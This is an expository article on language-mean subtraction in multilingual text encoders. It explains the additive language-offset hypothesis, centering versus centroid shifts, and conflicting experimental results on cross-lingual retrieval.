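# Language-mean subtraction and language-neutral subspaces in multilingual encoders

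## Multilingual encoders and the idea of a separate language component

A multilingual encoder is a neural network that turns text in many languages into vectors, ordered lists of numbers that a computer can compare. Engineers use such encoders mainly for search. The encoder turns a question and every document in a collection into vectors, and the search program returns the documents whose vectors lie closest to the question's. With an ideal encoder, the languages of the question and the documents would not affect the results. *LAReQA* (Roy, Constant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Thai speaker who wants to know whether a library has private meeting rooms, when the answer is in an Arabic review.

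In practice, multilingual encoders produce vectors that carry the language of a text along with its meaning. Language-mean subtraction averages the vectors of many texts in one language and subtracts that average from every vector in the language, in the hope that what remains is meaning. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) studied this method systematically under the name "centering" in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, building on an observation by Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* The method needs no translated text or further training, but it does require knowing which language each text is in. A related approach looks for a language-neutral subspace by removing the few directions along which languages differ and keeping the rest.

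*Query-aware routing for Cross-lingual performance gains in Encoders* (Jain and Kim, 2026) addresses the continuing problem that an encoder can search well within one language but less well when the question and document are in different languages. On a financial benchmark in English, Finnish and Swedish, their encoder averaged 0.241 across the six cross-language directions, on a 0-to-1 score for the top ten results. A small trained add-on for the questions raised the average to 0.291. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) takes an approach closer to subtraction, removing language identity after training.

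### From a text to a single vector

An encoder first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" and "##ing". *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the English encoder whose design the multilingual encoders below build on. Its vocabulary holds 30,000 pieces. A multilingual encoder has one larger vocabulary for all its languages. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) has about 120,000 pieces, and XLM-R, a later model from Facebook, has 250,000.

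Each token's initial vector depends only on the token and its position. The network then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the text, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden vector. mBERT has 12 layers and hidden vectors of 768 numbers, while the larger version of XLM-R has 24 layers and hidden vectors of 1,024 numbers. Researchers can take vectors from any layer, and the layers differ a good deal, so a language's average vector is specific to one model and one layer.

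Search calls for one vector per text, the sentence embedding. One common way to get it is mean pooling, which averages the hidden vectors h of the n tokens:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The other common way to represent a sentence is to take the last-layer hidden vector of CLS (for "classification"), a marker that BERT's input format places in front of every text. The marker passes through the layers like any other token, so its vector gathers information from the whole text.

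The choice between the CLS vector and mean pooling matters most in an encoder that has not been trained to compare sentences. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that BERT's CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), since pretraining used it only to judge whether one passage follows another. XLM-R lacks even that training, so Libovický and colleagues tried the CLS vector only on mBERT and its derivatives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a more general finding by Behrendt and colleagues that the CLS vector discards useful context from the other tokens and the middle layers. Training an encoder to compare sentences can nearly close the gap. *EASE* (2022) compares both methods on two multilingual encoders by how well their similarity scores correlate with human ratings. Mean pooling scored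 72.1 and 73.8 out of 100, and the plain CLS vector scored 72.0 and 73.4.

To compare two sentence embeddings a and b, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. Some encoders scale every vector to length 1, so the inner product equals the cosine. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *M3-Embedding*, do this with the CLS vector of their encoder, BGE-M3.

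### Encoders that predict words and encoders that match texts

mBERT and XLM-R learned by filling gaps. A training program hides some of the tokens in a passage (15% of them in BERT), and the network predicts the missing ones from the words on both sides. For mBERT the passages came from Wikipedia in 104 languages. Pires and colleagues point out that the input carries no label for its language and that nothing in the training explicitly rewards similar vectors for a sentence and its translation. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained XLM-R in much the same way on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages, again without translation pairs. Whatever agreement there is between languages in these two encoders is a by-product.

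If anything, training on masked-word prediction pushes the network to keep languages apart. The right word for a gap in a Finnish sentence is nearly always Finnish, so the hidden vectors have to encode the sentence's language. Pires and colleagues suggest this may be why translations are harder to match in mBERT's last few layers than in its middle ones. Libovický and colleagues also suspect BERT's other training task, next-sentence prediction, because language is a strong clue to whether two sentences belong side by side.

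LaBSE, multilingual-E5 and BGE-M3 had a further stage of training, on pairs of texts that belong together. In LaBSE, by Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, the pairs are translations. The other two encoders also learned from pairs such as a title and its article. The usual name for this kind of training is contrastive, and a common form of the quantity that it minimises is

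loss = −log [ exp(sim(q, p\*)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, p)/τ) ]

where q is one text, p\* its true partner, sim a similarity score, and τ a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. The sum runs over the true partner and a set of wrong candidates, often simply the partners of the other texts in the same training batch. The loss falls as q moves towards its own partner and away from the rest.

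Whether this training brings languages together depends on the pairs. It acts directly on the distance between languages when p\* is a translation of q, but may not affect that distance when both are in Spanish. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings*, report that translations make up 160 million of the roughly one billion pairs used in the first stage of training multilingual-E5. Most of the others match a title with its page, a comment with its reply or a question with its answer, and such texts are normally in the same language. Chen and colleagues used 1.2 billion pairs in 194 languages for BGE-M3, and added translations from two large collections specifically to create a common space.

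These encoders all began as masked-word models. BGE-M3 and the base and large sizes of multilingual-E5 were built from XLM-R, and LaBSE also started with masked-word pretraining. They therefore inherit a language signal from that pretraining, and later training reduces it by an amount that has to be measured.

### The additive hypothesis

The reasoning behind subtraction fits into one line:

e = s(language) + m(meaning)

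Libovický and colleagues hypothesize that mBERT's embedding e of a sentence is the sum of an offset s, which depends only on the language, and a vector m, which depends only on the sentence's meaning. A year earlier, in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), the same three researchers wrote that a constant shift approximates the identity of the language.

Two assumptions are at work here, and they can fail separately. One is that the offset is constant within a language: a Finnish court judgment and a Finnish text message get the same s. The other is that the encoder codes meaning alike in all languages, so that a sentence and its Hindi translation get the same m. Together they have a strong consequence. For any sentence in language A and its translation in language B,

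e(A) − e(B) = s(A) − s(B)

and the sentence itself has dropped out. The step from a text to its translation is then the same step every time.

If the offset varies, say with the style or subject of the text, subtracting a single average removes the typical offset but leaves the variation. A failure of the other assumption is worse for the method. Suppose the encoder represents the difference between past and present tense along one direction in English and another in Hindi. A shift cannot align the two directions, because it moves every point by the same amount without rotating the space. A linear map, which can rotate and stretch the space, might align them, but fitting one requires translated sentences.

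Libovický and colleagues use word frequency to explain why the offset would be roughly constant. Function words like "the" and "of" appear in almost every English sentence, so they strongly affect the English average, whereas the subject matter changes from sentence to sentence and tends to average out. This explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that the offset might vary between types of text, since a headline has far fewer function words than a paragraph of legal prose.

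The average in question is the language centroid, the mean of the vectors of many texts in one language. Put the additive formula into that definition and the centroid comes out as

c(language) = s(language) + average of m over the sampled texts

so the centroid is not quite the offset. It also contains the average meaning of whatever texts went into it. If the samples in all languages deal with the same mixture of subjects, that extra term is the same everywhere, and the difference between two centroids equals the difference between two offsets. If the Finnish sample consists of sports reports and the Hindi sample of court judgments, the difference between the centroids is partly a difference between sport and law. The formula does not, in any case, fix s on its own: add some vector to every offset, take it away from every m, and all the embeddings stay as they were. Only the differences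 between the offsets of languages have a definite value.

Researchers test whether vectors still carry information about language with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the vectors while the encoder stays frozen. For each language, the probe learns a weight vector w and a number b. It then computes w · e + b for a given embedding e and picks the language with the highest score. Libovický and colleagues drew 110,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 73 languages and held back 5,000 per language for testing. On mBERT's mean-pooled vectors, before any subtraction, the probe identified the correct language for 96% of the test sentences at the best layer, compared with a little over 1% for random guessing. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the information is present in linear form, but low accuracy doesn't show that it is absent, because a more flexible classifier might still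 find it.

### Searching one language and searching many

A probe measures what information the vectors contain, not how well they work for search. Cross-lingual search comes in two forms, and an encoder can do well at one and badly at the other. In a one-language pool, all the candidates are in the same language, such as English documents for a German question. In a mixed-language pool, the candidates are in several languages, usually including the question's language.

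When the pool contains only English documents, the search succeeds as long as the right document is nearer to the German question than the others are, even if all of them are far from it. Roy and colleagues call this property weak alignment. Strong alignment requires every relevant text to be closer to the question than every irrelevant one, whatever their languages. An encoder without strong alignment may rank an irrelevant German document above an English one that answers the question, simply because the first is in German. This tendency is called same-language bias, and a one-language pool cannot reveal it because all the documents are in the same language.

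Three benchmarks recur in the literature. Tatoeba takes up to 1,000 sentences in each of 112 languages and tests whether the encoder can find the English translation of each. BUCC tests whether it can find the translation pairs in two large monolingual collections, one in English and the other in French, German, Russian or Chinese. Both tests look for matches in only one language at a time, so they test only weak alignment. LAReQA tests whether the encoder can find a question's correct answers in a mixed-language pool. In the larger of its two sets, each question has eleven correct answers, one per language.

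Accuracy on Tatoeba gives some idea of how much the two kinds of encoder differ before any correction. Feng and colleagues cite 57.3% for the large XLM-R on a selection of 37 languages, against 84.4% for LASER, an older encoder trained on translations. Their own LaBSE reached 95.0% on a nearly identical selection of 36. A correction therefore has far more room to improve XLM-R than LaBSE. Small differences between papers call for some caution, since Feng and colleagues report 83.7% for LaBSE on all 112 languages, while Wang and colleagues give 81.1%.

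If the additive hypothesis were exactly right, and the centroids did not reflect differences in subject matter, subtracting each language's centroid would give a sentence and its translation the same vector. A probe could then no longer identify the language, and adding the German centroid minus the English centroid to an English sentence's vector would give the vector of its German translation. Real encoders may not behave this way exactly, so experiments are needed to measure how close each one comes. They can test whether subtraction improves search, what language information remains afterwards, and whether adding the offset between two languages amounts to translation.

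## How subtracting a language's mean changes similarity

To center an encoder's vectors, a researcher computes one centroid per language at the chosen layer and subtracts it from every vector in that language:

e′ = e − c(language)

The rule is the same for questions and documents, and the averaging happens only once.

Libovický and colleagues estimated each language's mean from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. *Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2020) used 5,000 sentences per language, stripped of punctuation, for 19 languages, and took the vectors from the last layer of mBERT or XLM-R. In *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) averaged token vectors instead of sentence embeddings, so long sentences count for more than short ones. They tuned the choice of layer because they did not know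 beforehand which layer's mean would best represent a language. For search, the mean can be subtracted before or after mean pooling with the same result, because subtracting the same mean vector from every token vector also subtracts it from their average.

### What the offsets add to a similarity score

Suppose the additive hypothesis holds. A question q in language A then has the vector m(q) + s(A), and a document d in language B has the vector m(d) + s(B). Their inner product multiplies out into four terms:

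q · d = m(q)·m(d) + m(q)·s(B) + s(A)·m(d) + s(A)·s(B)

Only m(q)·m(d) measures how similar the two meanings are. The other terms don't change the ranking if they add the same amount to every candidate's score, because a ranking depends only on the differences between scores.

In a one-language pool, B is the same for all candidates, so m(q)·s(B) and s(A)·s(B) are constant and only s(A)·m(d) can disturb the ranking. In a mixed-language pool, B varies between candidates, so both terms containing s(B) vary too. When the document is in the question's own language, s(A)·s(B) becomes the squared length of that language's offset, which is typically larger than its value for another language, and this difference produces same-language bias. The term m(q)·s(B) also raises scores for some languages relative to others, depending on the question.

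A search program can keep the s(B) terms constant by ranking each language separately. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) found that taking ten passages from each language raised retrieval accuracy in its Arabic–English experiments.

The expansion is exact for inner products, so it is also exact for cosines in encoders that scale their vectors to length 1. In other encoders, the cosine also divides by the length of the document vector, |m(d) + s(B)|, so the offset affects the score through the denominator as well.

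For example, suppose the English offset is (2, 0, 0) and the German offset is (−2, 0, 0). An English question with the meaning (0, 1, 0) then has the vector (2, 1, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0) after centering. The table compares the question with three candidates.

| Candidate | Vector | Cosine before | Centered vector | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German translation of the question | (−2, 1, 0) | −0.6 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
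| Unrelated English text | (2, 0, 1) | 0.8 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Unrelated German text | (−2, 0, 1) | −0.8 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

Before centering, A's similarity is 0.8 with the unrelated English text and −0.6 with the translation. The English text scores higher because s(A)·s(B) is 4 for it and −4 for the German texts, while the meaning term adds only 1 for the translation and 0 for the others. Centering reverses the order, giving the translation a similarity of 1 and the unrelated English text a similarity of 0.

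If the pool contains only the two German texts, the translation ranks first even without centering, with a score of −0.6 against −0.8. Both texts have the same −4, so it cancels out of the comparison. Centering widens the gap but doesn't change the order. A test with a one-language pool would therefore show no benefit from centering here, although the uncorrected encoder fails completely once the pool also contains an English text.

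The term s(A)·m(d) can still cause ranking errors in a one-language pool. Suppose another unrelated German text has the meaning vector (2, 0, 1), which lies partly along the English offset. Adding the German offset gives (0, 0, 1), whose cosine with the question is 0, higher than the translation's −0.6. After centering, the unrelated text's cosine is still 0, but the translation's is 1.

A document's average score over many English questions is its inner product with the English centroid, so documents with a large inner product tend to score higher on English questions. Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013) showed in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs* that items similar to the mean of the data tend to become hubs, which are items that appear among the nearest neighbours of many others. Subtracting the mean removes this source of hubs because every item's inner product with the new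 mean is zero.

Suzuki and colleagues tested this on 1,000 artificial vectors in ten clusters. Centering raised the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that came from its own cluster from 22.7% to 31.6%. On a collection of Reuters texts in ten classes, the share rose from 38.4% to 41.0%. They subtracted a single mean from the whole collection and compared inner products instead of cosines. Their results support the explanation of how a mean distorts rankings, but they did not test search across languages.

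In the expansion, subtracting the English centroid from the question removes the terms s(A)·m(d) and s(A)·s(B). Subtracting the centroid of each document's language removes m(q)·s(B) and s(A)·s(B). If scores are inner products and all the documents are in one language, correcting only the documents doesn't change their ranking for a given question, because it shifts all their scores by the same amount.

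### Centering and centroid shift

A centroid shift moves the vectors of one language to where those of another lie, instead of moving every language to the origin. To bring a document from language B to language A, add A's centroid and subtract B's:

d′ = d + c(A) − c(B)

Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, comes out the same either way. The distance depends only on the difference between the vectors, and the two differences are equal:

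(q − c(A)) − (d − c(B)) = q − (d + c(A) − c(B))

Pires and colleagues used a centroid shift in their mBERT experiment and looked for the nearest vector by Euclidean distance. Centering with the same averages would have given exactly the same matches.

Cosines can differ between centering and shifting because they measure angles from the origin, and centering moves the origin relative to the texts. After a shift into language A, the question and the document each equal their centered version plus c(A). In the example, shifting the German texts into English adds (4, 0, 0) to each centered vector. The translation becomes (2, 1, 0), the same as the question, with a cosine of 1. Both unrelated texts in the table now score 0.8, compared with 0 after centering. The translation still ranks first, but its margin shrinks from 1 to 0.2. The German text that leaned towards English moves to (4, 0, 1)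 and scores 0.87, so the shift removes only part of its undeserved advantage.

The vector c(A), which centering removes and a shift keeps, is the shared mean of all the languages plus language A's departure from that mean. In the example, the English and German offsets cancel out, so the shared mean is zero and c(A) is just the departure. In a real encoder, the shared mean can be much larger than the departure, and then the two methods differ mostly in whether they keep the shared mean.

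Liu and colleagues argue that centering is more sensitive than shifting to errors in the estimated centroids, because subtraction usually leaves a shorter vector and a given error turns a short vector further than a long one. Suppose the German centroid in the example is off by 0.3 along the third axis. After centering, the translation has length 1 and the error turns it by about 17°. After a shift, it has length √5 and the same error turns it by about 8°.

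However, the shift also brings the unrelated texts closer to the question, from 90° to 37°. The error and the gap it has to bridge both shrink, in nearly the same proportion. The argument explains why the methods can give different results, but not which ranks better. Liu and colleagues found such differences in experiments with mBERT, and *SHIFT* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports them for newer encoders.

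### The size of the shared mean

Ren, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, computed the mean vector for each of 38 embedding models over 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences. Nearly all the models they checked produce vectors of length 1, so the mean would have a length of about 0 if the vectors were spread evenly in all directions and 1 if they were all identical. The mean's length ranged from 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 0.86 for e5-small. Among the multilingual models, it was 0.63 for gte-multilingual-base and 0.85 for multilingual-e5-large-instruct. The sample is not typical, because Ren and colleagues added models with large means after noticing that such models gained most from a correction.

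When embeddings have length 1, the average cosine between independently chosen texts in a language equals the squared length of that language's mean vector. In multilingual-e5-large-instruct, two unrelated English sentences therefore have an average cosine of about 0.72.

A mean computed from English text could be specific to English. To test this, Ren and colleagues recomputed the mean embedding of multilingual-e5-large-instruct from 10,000 sentences in each of ten languages, including English, Chinese, Arabic and Korean. The combined mean had a length of 0.843, against 0.849 for English alone. It would have been much shorter if the languages' means had pointed in very different directions, because they would have partly cancelled. The angle between the English and combined means was 13.2° (cosine 0.973). English made up a tenth of the sentences, which brings the two slightly closer together,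 but most of the English mean is clearly shared with the other languages.

The same figures imply that, in this model, an English sentence has an average cosine of about 0.69 with unrelated sentences in the other nine languages, compared with 0.72 with unrelated English sentences. This difference of about 0.03 is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but it can still change the order of results when good and bad matches have similar scores.

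Ren and colleagues tried two ways of removing the mean. One subtracts it and scales the result back to length 1. The other, projection, removes only the part of each vector along the mean's direction, so to a first approximation an error in the mean's estimated length has no effect. They tested 38 models, each on more than 600 tasks from the Massive Multilingual Text Embedding Benchmark. On classification tasks, projection clearly improved 29 models and clearly worsened none. On retrieval tasks, it helped 22 and hurt 4, but five models from the Snowflake family accounted for about four-fifths of the total effect.

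The gains were modest. In a separate comparison of five models, projection added 0.62 points out of 100 for multilingual-e5-large-instruct and 0.69 for a Snowflake model. The other three changed less, and one of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, lost 0.05 points. Simple subtraction added between 0.03 and 0.59 points. Whitening, a much stronger correction that rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, made all five models worse, by up to 5.18 points.

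These results concern a single mean, estimated from English and subtracted from texts in every language. Subtracting the same vector everywhere does not change the distances between languages, so the gains are not evidence that removing language offsets helps. They instead reflect the extra step that separates centering from a centroid shift, and simple subtraction of the mean improved scores by well under one point in these five models. That estimate is uncertain for multilingual search because Ren and colleagues did not repeat the evaluation with the ten-language mean and left multilingual re-evaluation to future work.

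### Choosing the texts to average

The reasoning so far depends on the centroids differing only by the languages' offsets, which requires samples with the same average meaning in every language. Liu and colleagues assume that a language's mean contains no information about meaning, which is a stronger assumption than they need.

When the average meanings differ, centering introduces an error. If t(A) is the average meaning of the texts used to compute A's centroid, subtracting that centroid from a text in A with meaning m leaves m − t(A), while its translation in B becomes m − t(B). The two should be equal, but they differ by t(B) − t(A). For example, if the samples are Finnish sports reports and Hindi court judgments, centering removes much of what marks a Finnish match report as being about sport. It leaves that part in the Hindi translation and subtracts a legal component that the translation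 never had.

Subtracting the mean can remove a text's meaning entirely if every text in the language sample is about the same subject as that text. Suppose the German sample in the earlier example contains only texts about the subject of the question, so the German centroid is (−2, 1, 0) instead of (−2, 0, 0). Subtracting it from the translation leaves (0, 0, 0), which has no direction, so its cosine with any other vector is undefined. If nearly all the texts are about that subject, subtraction leaves a very short vector whose direction depends largely on small errors.

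Averaging more texts reduces the random error in a language's mean but does not remove the effect of differences in subject matter between the language samples. Based on the figures for multilingual-e5-large-instruct, 5,000 independently chosen sentences would typically put the English mean within about 0.007 of its true position, far less than the distance of about 0.2 between the English and ten-language means. Wikipedia samples may still differ in subject matter, because its language editions do not cover the same subjects in the same proportions.

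Using translated texts prevents differences in topic from distorting the estimated difference between two languages. Pires and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of sentences, subtracted the vector of each sentence from that of its translation and averaged the results. Jang and colleagues did the same with 533,000 passages from mMARCO, a collection of English passages with machine translations into other languages. If the additive hypothesis holds, the meaning cancels within every pair, so it no longer matters what the texts are about. The average of these differences equals the difference between the centroids of the two sides, so centering gets the same benefit if its centroids come from the same texts in every language.

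However, the method now needs translations, which centering was meant to avoid. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the machine translations may affect their offsets. Translated pairs also cannot help if the offset varies with the type of text. For example, an offset estimated from web passages may not suit legal documents.

Some encoders expect an instruction or a short label in front of each text, and this added text can change the mean. Ren and colleagues found that a retrieval instruction turned the mean of multilingual-e5-large-instruct by 7.8°, and a classification instruction turned it by 29.7°, which is more than twice the angle between the English and ten-language means. Leaving out the instruction when computing a centroid could therefore cause a larger error than using the wrong language. In multilingual-e5-large, questions and documents take different labels ("query:"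 and "passage:"), so they may need separate centroids even within one language.

### Why the method needs language labels

Both centering and a centroid shift require the language of every text, because the program must choose a centroid. A wrong label can be worse than no correction. If the program mislabels the example's German translation as English, it subtracts (2, 0, 0) from (−2, 1, 0) and gets (−4, 1, 0). The offset doubles, and the cosine with the centered question is 0.24 instead of 1. A text that mixes two languages has no single correct label.

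The program can identify each document's language while building the index. Identifying a question's language is harder, because questions are often short and must be answered quickly. Jang and colleagues avoid this problem by shifting the document vectors into the language of the questions and leaving the question vectors unchanged. This works when all the questions are in one known language. For questions in many languages, they use English as a common reference, and a program that also shifts the questions into English has to know their languages too.

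They also tested how imperfect labels affect the results by replacing the true document languages with guesses from FastText, an automatic language identifier. The guesses were right for 88% of documents on average across five mixed-language test collections. On a 0-to-1 score for the top twenty results, multilingual-e5-large averaged 0.499 without correction, 0.600 with the guesses, and 0.613 with the true labels. On a collection of Chinese and Russian documents, where FastText was right only half the time, the scores were 0.409 without correction, 0.421 with the guesses, and 0.448 with the true labels.

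## Results when searching within one other language

The first experiments on removing language means all searched pools containing only one language, so they measure weak alignment and cannot reveal same-language bias. They consistently show that mBERT's representations of different languages differ largely by a constant offset, but their results conflict on whether centering helps search.

### A constant step between translations

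Pires and colleagues tested whether the difference between a sentence's vector and its translation's vector is the same for every sentence. They used 5,000 English–German sentence pairs from WMT16, a 2016 machine translation competition. At every layer of mBERT, they added the average German-minus-English difference to each English sentence's mean-pooled vector and checked whether the nearest German vector, by Euclidean distance, was its translation's.

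The nearest neighbor was the correct translation for more than half of the sentences at every layer except the bottom ones. A random guess would be right once in 5,000 tries. Accuracy followed a similar pattern across layers for English–Russian and Hindi–Urdu, although Hindi and Urdu use different scripts. Pires and colleagues suggest that the bottom layers do worse because they hold more information about individual tokens, which differ most between languages that share few word pieces. Accuracy also fell in the last few layers.

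No constant vector brings these English sentences closer to their translations, in mean squared distance, than the average step. Pires and colleagues computed this step from the same pairs they tested. Each pair makes up only one five-thousandth of the average, so this hardly helps a sentence find its own translation, but it does ensure that the step suits the type of text. More importantly, they give no accuracy for unshifted vectors. Search in a one-language pool can succeed without any correction, so their experiment shows that a constant step is compatible with good matching, but not how much the step contributes.

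### Centering compared with a fitted projection

Libovický and colleagues made the missing comparison using 3,000 test sentences from WMT14, each available in six languages, which gives 30 search directions. Five of the languages were Czech, English, French, German and Russian. The sixth is Hindi in their description of the data but Spanish in their results. For each sentence, they picked the one with the highest cosine similarity among the 3,000 in the other language.

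The experiments compared uncorrected vectors, centered vectors, and vectors projected into the space of English. The projection is a linear map, fitted on 500 to 3,000 translated sentence pairs per language to bring sentence vectors as close as possible to those of their English translations. It has about 590,000 parameters, while centering uses only the 768 values of the centroid and requires no translations.

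The table gives the average accuracy with mean pooling and the share of errors that each step removes. The last column compares projection with centering. For mBERT, 16.2% of searches fail after centering and 1.7% after projection, so projection removes about 90% of the errors that remain after centering.

| Vectors | Uncorrected | Centered | Projected | Errors removed by centering | Remaining errors removed by projection |
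|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 77.6% | 83.8% | 98.3% | 28% | 90% |
| XLM-R | 88.3% | 92.3% | 99.6% | 34% | 95% |
| DistilmBERT | 60.0% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 43% | 91% |
| UDify | 31.4% | 56.4% | 90.6% | 36% | 78% |
| Static word vectors | 11.3% | 49.6% | 65.0% | 43% | 31% |

DistilmBERT is a six-layer model trained to imitate mBERT, and UDify is mBERT fine-tuned to analyse grammar in 75 languages. Static word vectors give each word the same vector in every context. The ones in this test had already been aligned across languages with bilingual dictionaries, yet averaging them over a sentence found the right translation only 11.3% of the time. Centering more than quadrupled that figure, probably because frequent function words dominate these averages and centering removes their typical contribution.

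Centering also helped mBERT's CLS vector, but less, raising accuracy from 63.9% to 68.4% and removing 12% of the errors. Libovický and colleagues also trained mBERT further so that a classifier could not recognise the language from its vectors. With mean pooling, this version's accuracy was 75.5% before centering and 82.8% after, slightly below ordinary mBERT both times.

A linear projection fixes most of the failures that remain after centering. mBERT's vectors therefore contain the information needed to match these sentences, but centering alone does not align it across languages. If the additive hypothesis held exactly, centering would have left the projection little to improve.

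The projection may have done better than centroid subtraction for two reasons other than rotation, so the experiment cannot establish that the languages' meaning directions are rotated against each other. First, a map fitted to predict English vectors gives little weight to directions that don't help the prediction, which could itself improve search. Second, the map's training pairs came from the WMT14 development data and so probably resembled the test sentences, whereas the centroids came from Wikipedia. Estimating the centroids from the development data would have shown how much of the gap comes from the type of text.

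Results for individual language pairs suggest that the languages differ by more than an offset. At mBERT's eighth layer, the best one for this task, accuracy ranged from 78% (English and Czech, in one direction) to 87% (Spanish and French, in one direction). These scores are probably centered, since they average 82.5%, more than the best uncorrected result. Czech and Russian, which are related, matched each other better than either matched English. If languages differed only by a constant offset, centering would remove it and relatedness should not matter. XLM-R's scores were more even, from 90% to 94%.

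### A harder test of similarity

Finding a translation among 3,000 mostly unrelated sentences requires only a rough match in meaning. Libovický and colleagues also tried a task that depends on finer differences, estimating the quality of a machine translation without a correct translation for comparison. They measured the cosine distance between an English sentence and its German machine translation, and correlated this distance with how much editing a human translator had to do.

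Uncorrected vectors showed no correlation with the amount of editing. After centering, the correlation was 0.005 for mBERT and 0.001 for XLM-R. After projection, it was 0.163 and 0.190. Libovický and colleagues describe both methods as giving a mild correlation, but only projection did. The uncased version of mBERT did little better in their 2019 paper, with 0.027 after centering and 0.204 after projection.

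A small neural network trained on examples of translations and their edits reached 0.419 with mBERT's vectors for both sentences and 0.362 with only the vector for the English sentence. The task was therefore predictable largely from how hard the English sentence was to translate, which the distance between two vectors does not directly measure. The near-zero result for centering is partly due to this choice of task, but it still shows that the gain in search accuracy does not carry over to judging small differences in meaning.

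### Why centering made search worse in another experiment

Liu and colleagues tested centering on mBERT in the same year and found that it made results worse. Their setup looks much like that of Libovický and colleagues, with the eighth layer, mean pooling, cosine similarity and a one-language pool. They used BUCC and Tatoeba, and they compared centering with a centroid shift, which Libovický and colleagues did not try.

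| Test | Uncorrected | Centered | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUCC, German | 63.2 | 59.6 | 65.8 |
| BUCC, French | 62.5 | 59.3 | 64.0 |
| BUCC, Chinese | 50.5 | 45.4 | 52.5 |
| BUCC, Russian | 11.7 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| Tatoeba, Arabic | 24.5 | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| Tatoeba, Russian | 63.6 | 59.6 | 59.4 |
| Tatoeba, Vietnamese | 61.0 | 51.2 | 51.5 |
| Tatoeba, average of 11 languages | 48.4 | 45.7 | 48.8 |

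In all four BUCC languages, centering lowered the score and the shift raised it. The Russian figures should be read with caution because the uncorrected score was 68.6 on the development set but 11.7 on the test set, which Liu and colleagues do not explain. On Tatoeba, centering lowered the score in ten of the eleven languages and left Thai unchanged. The shift raised the score in eight languages and lowered it in Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese. Those losses, including 9.5 points in Vietnamese, cancelled most of the gains, so the average gain was 0.4 points.

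Liu and colleagues also tried MUSE, which learns a rotation between two languages without translated text. It failed almost completely, scoring 1.3 on Tatoeba for German. The near-perfect projections in the other experiment therefore depended on being fitted to translated sentences.

The shift removes the difference between the languages' means, and centering also removes the mean that the shift keeps. Comparing uncorrected with shifted vectors in the table shows the effect of the first step, and comparing shifted with centered vectors shows the effect of the second.

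In German on BUCC, the first effect raises the score by 2.5 points and the second lowers it by 6.2. In Vietnamese on Tatoeba, nearly all of the loss comes from the first effect, and removing the rest of the mean lowers the score by only another 0.3 points. In Russian, removing the rest of the mean raises the score by 0.2 points.

Liu and colleagues attribute the harm to errors in the estimated language means, which rotate the centered vectors more than the shifted ones because the centered vectors are shorter. Random error is unlikely to be large enough to explain the harm. A mean estimated from 1,000 independent sentences is typically off by about 3% of the typical length of a centered vector, which would rotate such a vector by less than two degrees. Tatoeba has up to 1,000 sentences per language, and BUCC has far more. The means should also suit the texts, because Liu and colleagues report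 computing them on "the whole dataset", presumably the benchmark's own sentences.

The comparison between the two experiments supports the same conclusion. Libovický and colleagues computed their centroids from Wikipedia and applied them to a different collection, which should have made their errors larger, but centering still improved their results.

The choice of languages doesn't explain the disagreement either. German, French, Spanish and Russian appear in both experiments, and centering lowered the Tatoeba score in all four. One remaining difference is how the researchers averaged. Liu and colleagues averaged over tokens, which gives long sentences more weight, but they searched with sentence averages. If short and long sentences have different typical vectors, for example because a full stop makes up a larger share of a short sentence, the token mean is not the centre of the sentence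 embeddings, and more data would not fix this. Liu and colleagues would then be right that a badly placed centroid harms centering more, but the cause would be the averaging rather than too small a sample. This is an inference that neither group tested.

Removing the shared mean could also harm results even if the centroids are exact. When a long shared mean stays in place, ranking by cosine comes close to ranking by Euclidean distance, which reflects both how far each sentence lies from its language's average and in which direction. After centering, cosine reflects only the direction. This would make the successful shift of Liu and colleagues comparable to the experiment by Pires and colleagues, who used Euclidean distance from the start. Rerunning the BUCC test with Euclidean distance would be a simple way to check this, because centering and shifting must then produce identical rankings.

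In newer encoders, removing a shared mean can improve or worsen search. When Ren and colleagues subtracted a single English mean from the embeddings of 38 models, search clearly improved in 19 and clearly worsened in seven. Two multilingual Granite models got worse under both subtraction and projection, which suggests that the mean direction itself was useful for search. In potion-multilingual-128M, subtraction clearly hurt search while projection clearly helped, although both used the same mean from 100,000 sentences.

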